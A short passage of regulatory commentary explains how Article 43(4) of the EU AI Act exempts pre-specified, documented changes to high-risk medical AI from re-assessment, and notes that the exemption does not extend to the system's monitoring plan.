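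Another part of the Act is closer to the FDA's approach. A high-risk system normally needs a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented during the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that description has to be. The exemption covers changes to the AI system, not to its monitor, so a provider that wants limits on the monitor's tuning has to write them into the monitoring plan on its own initiative.
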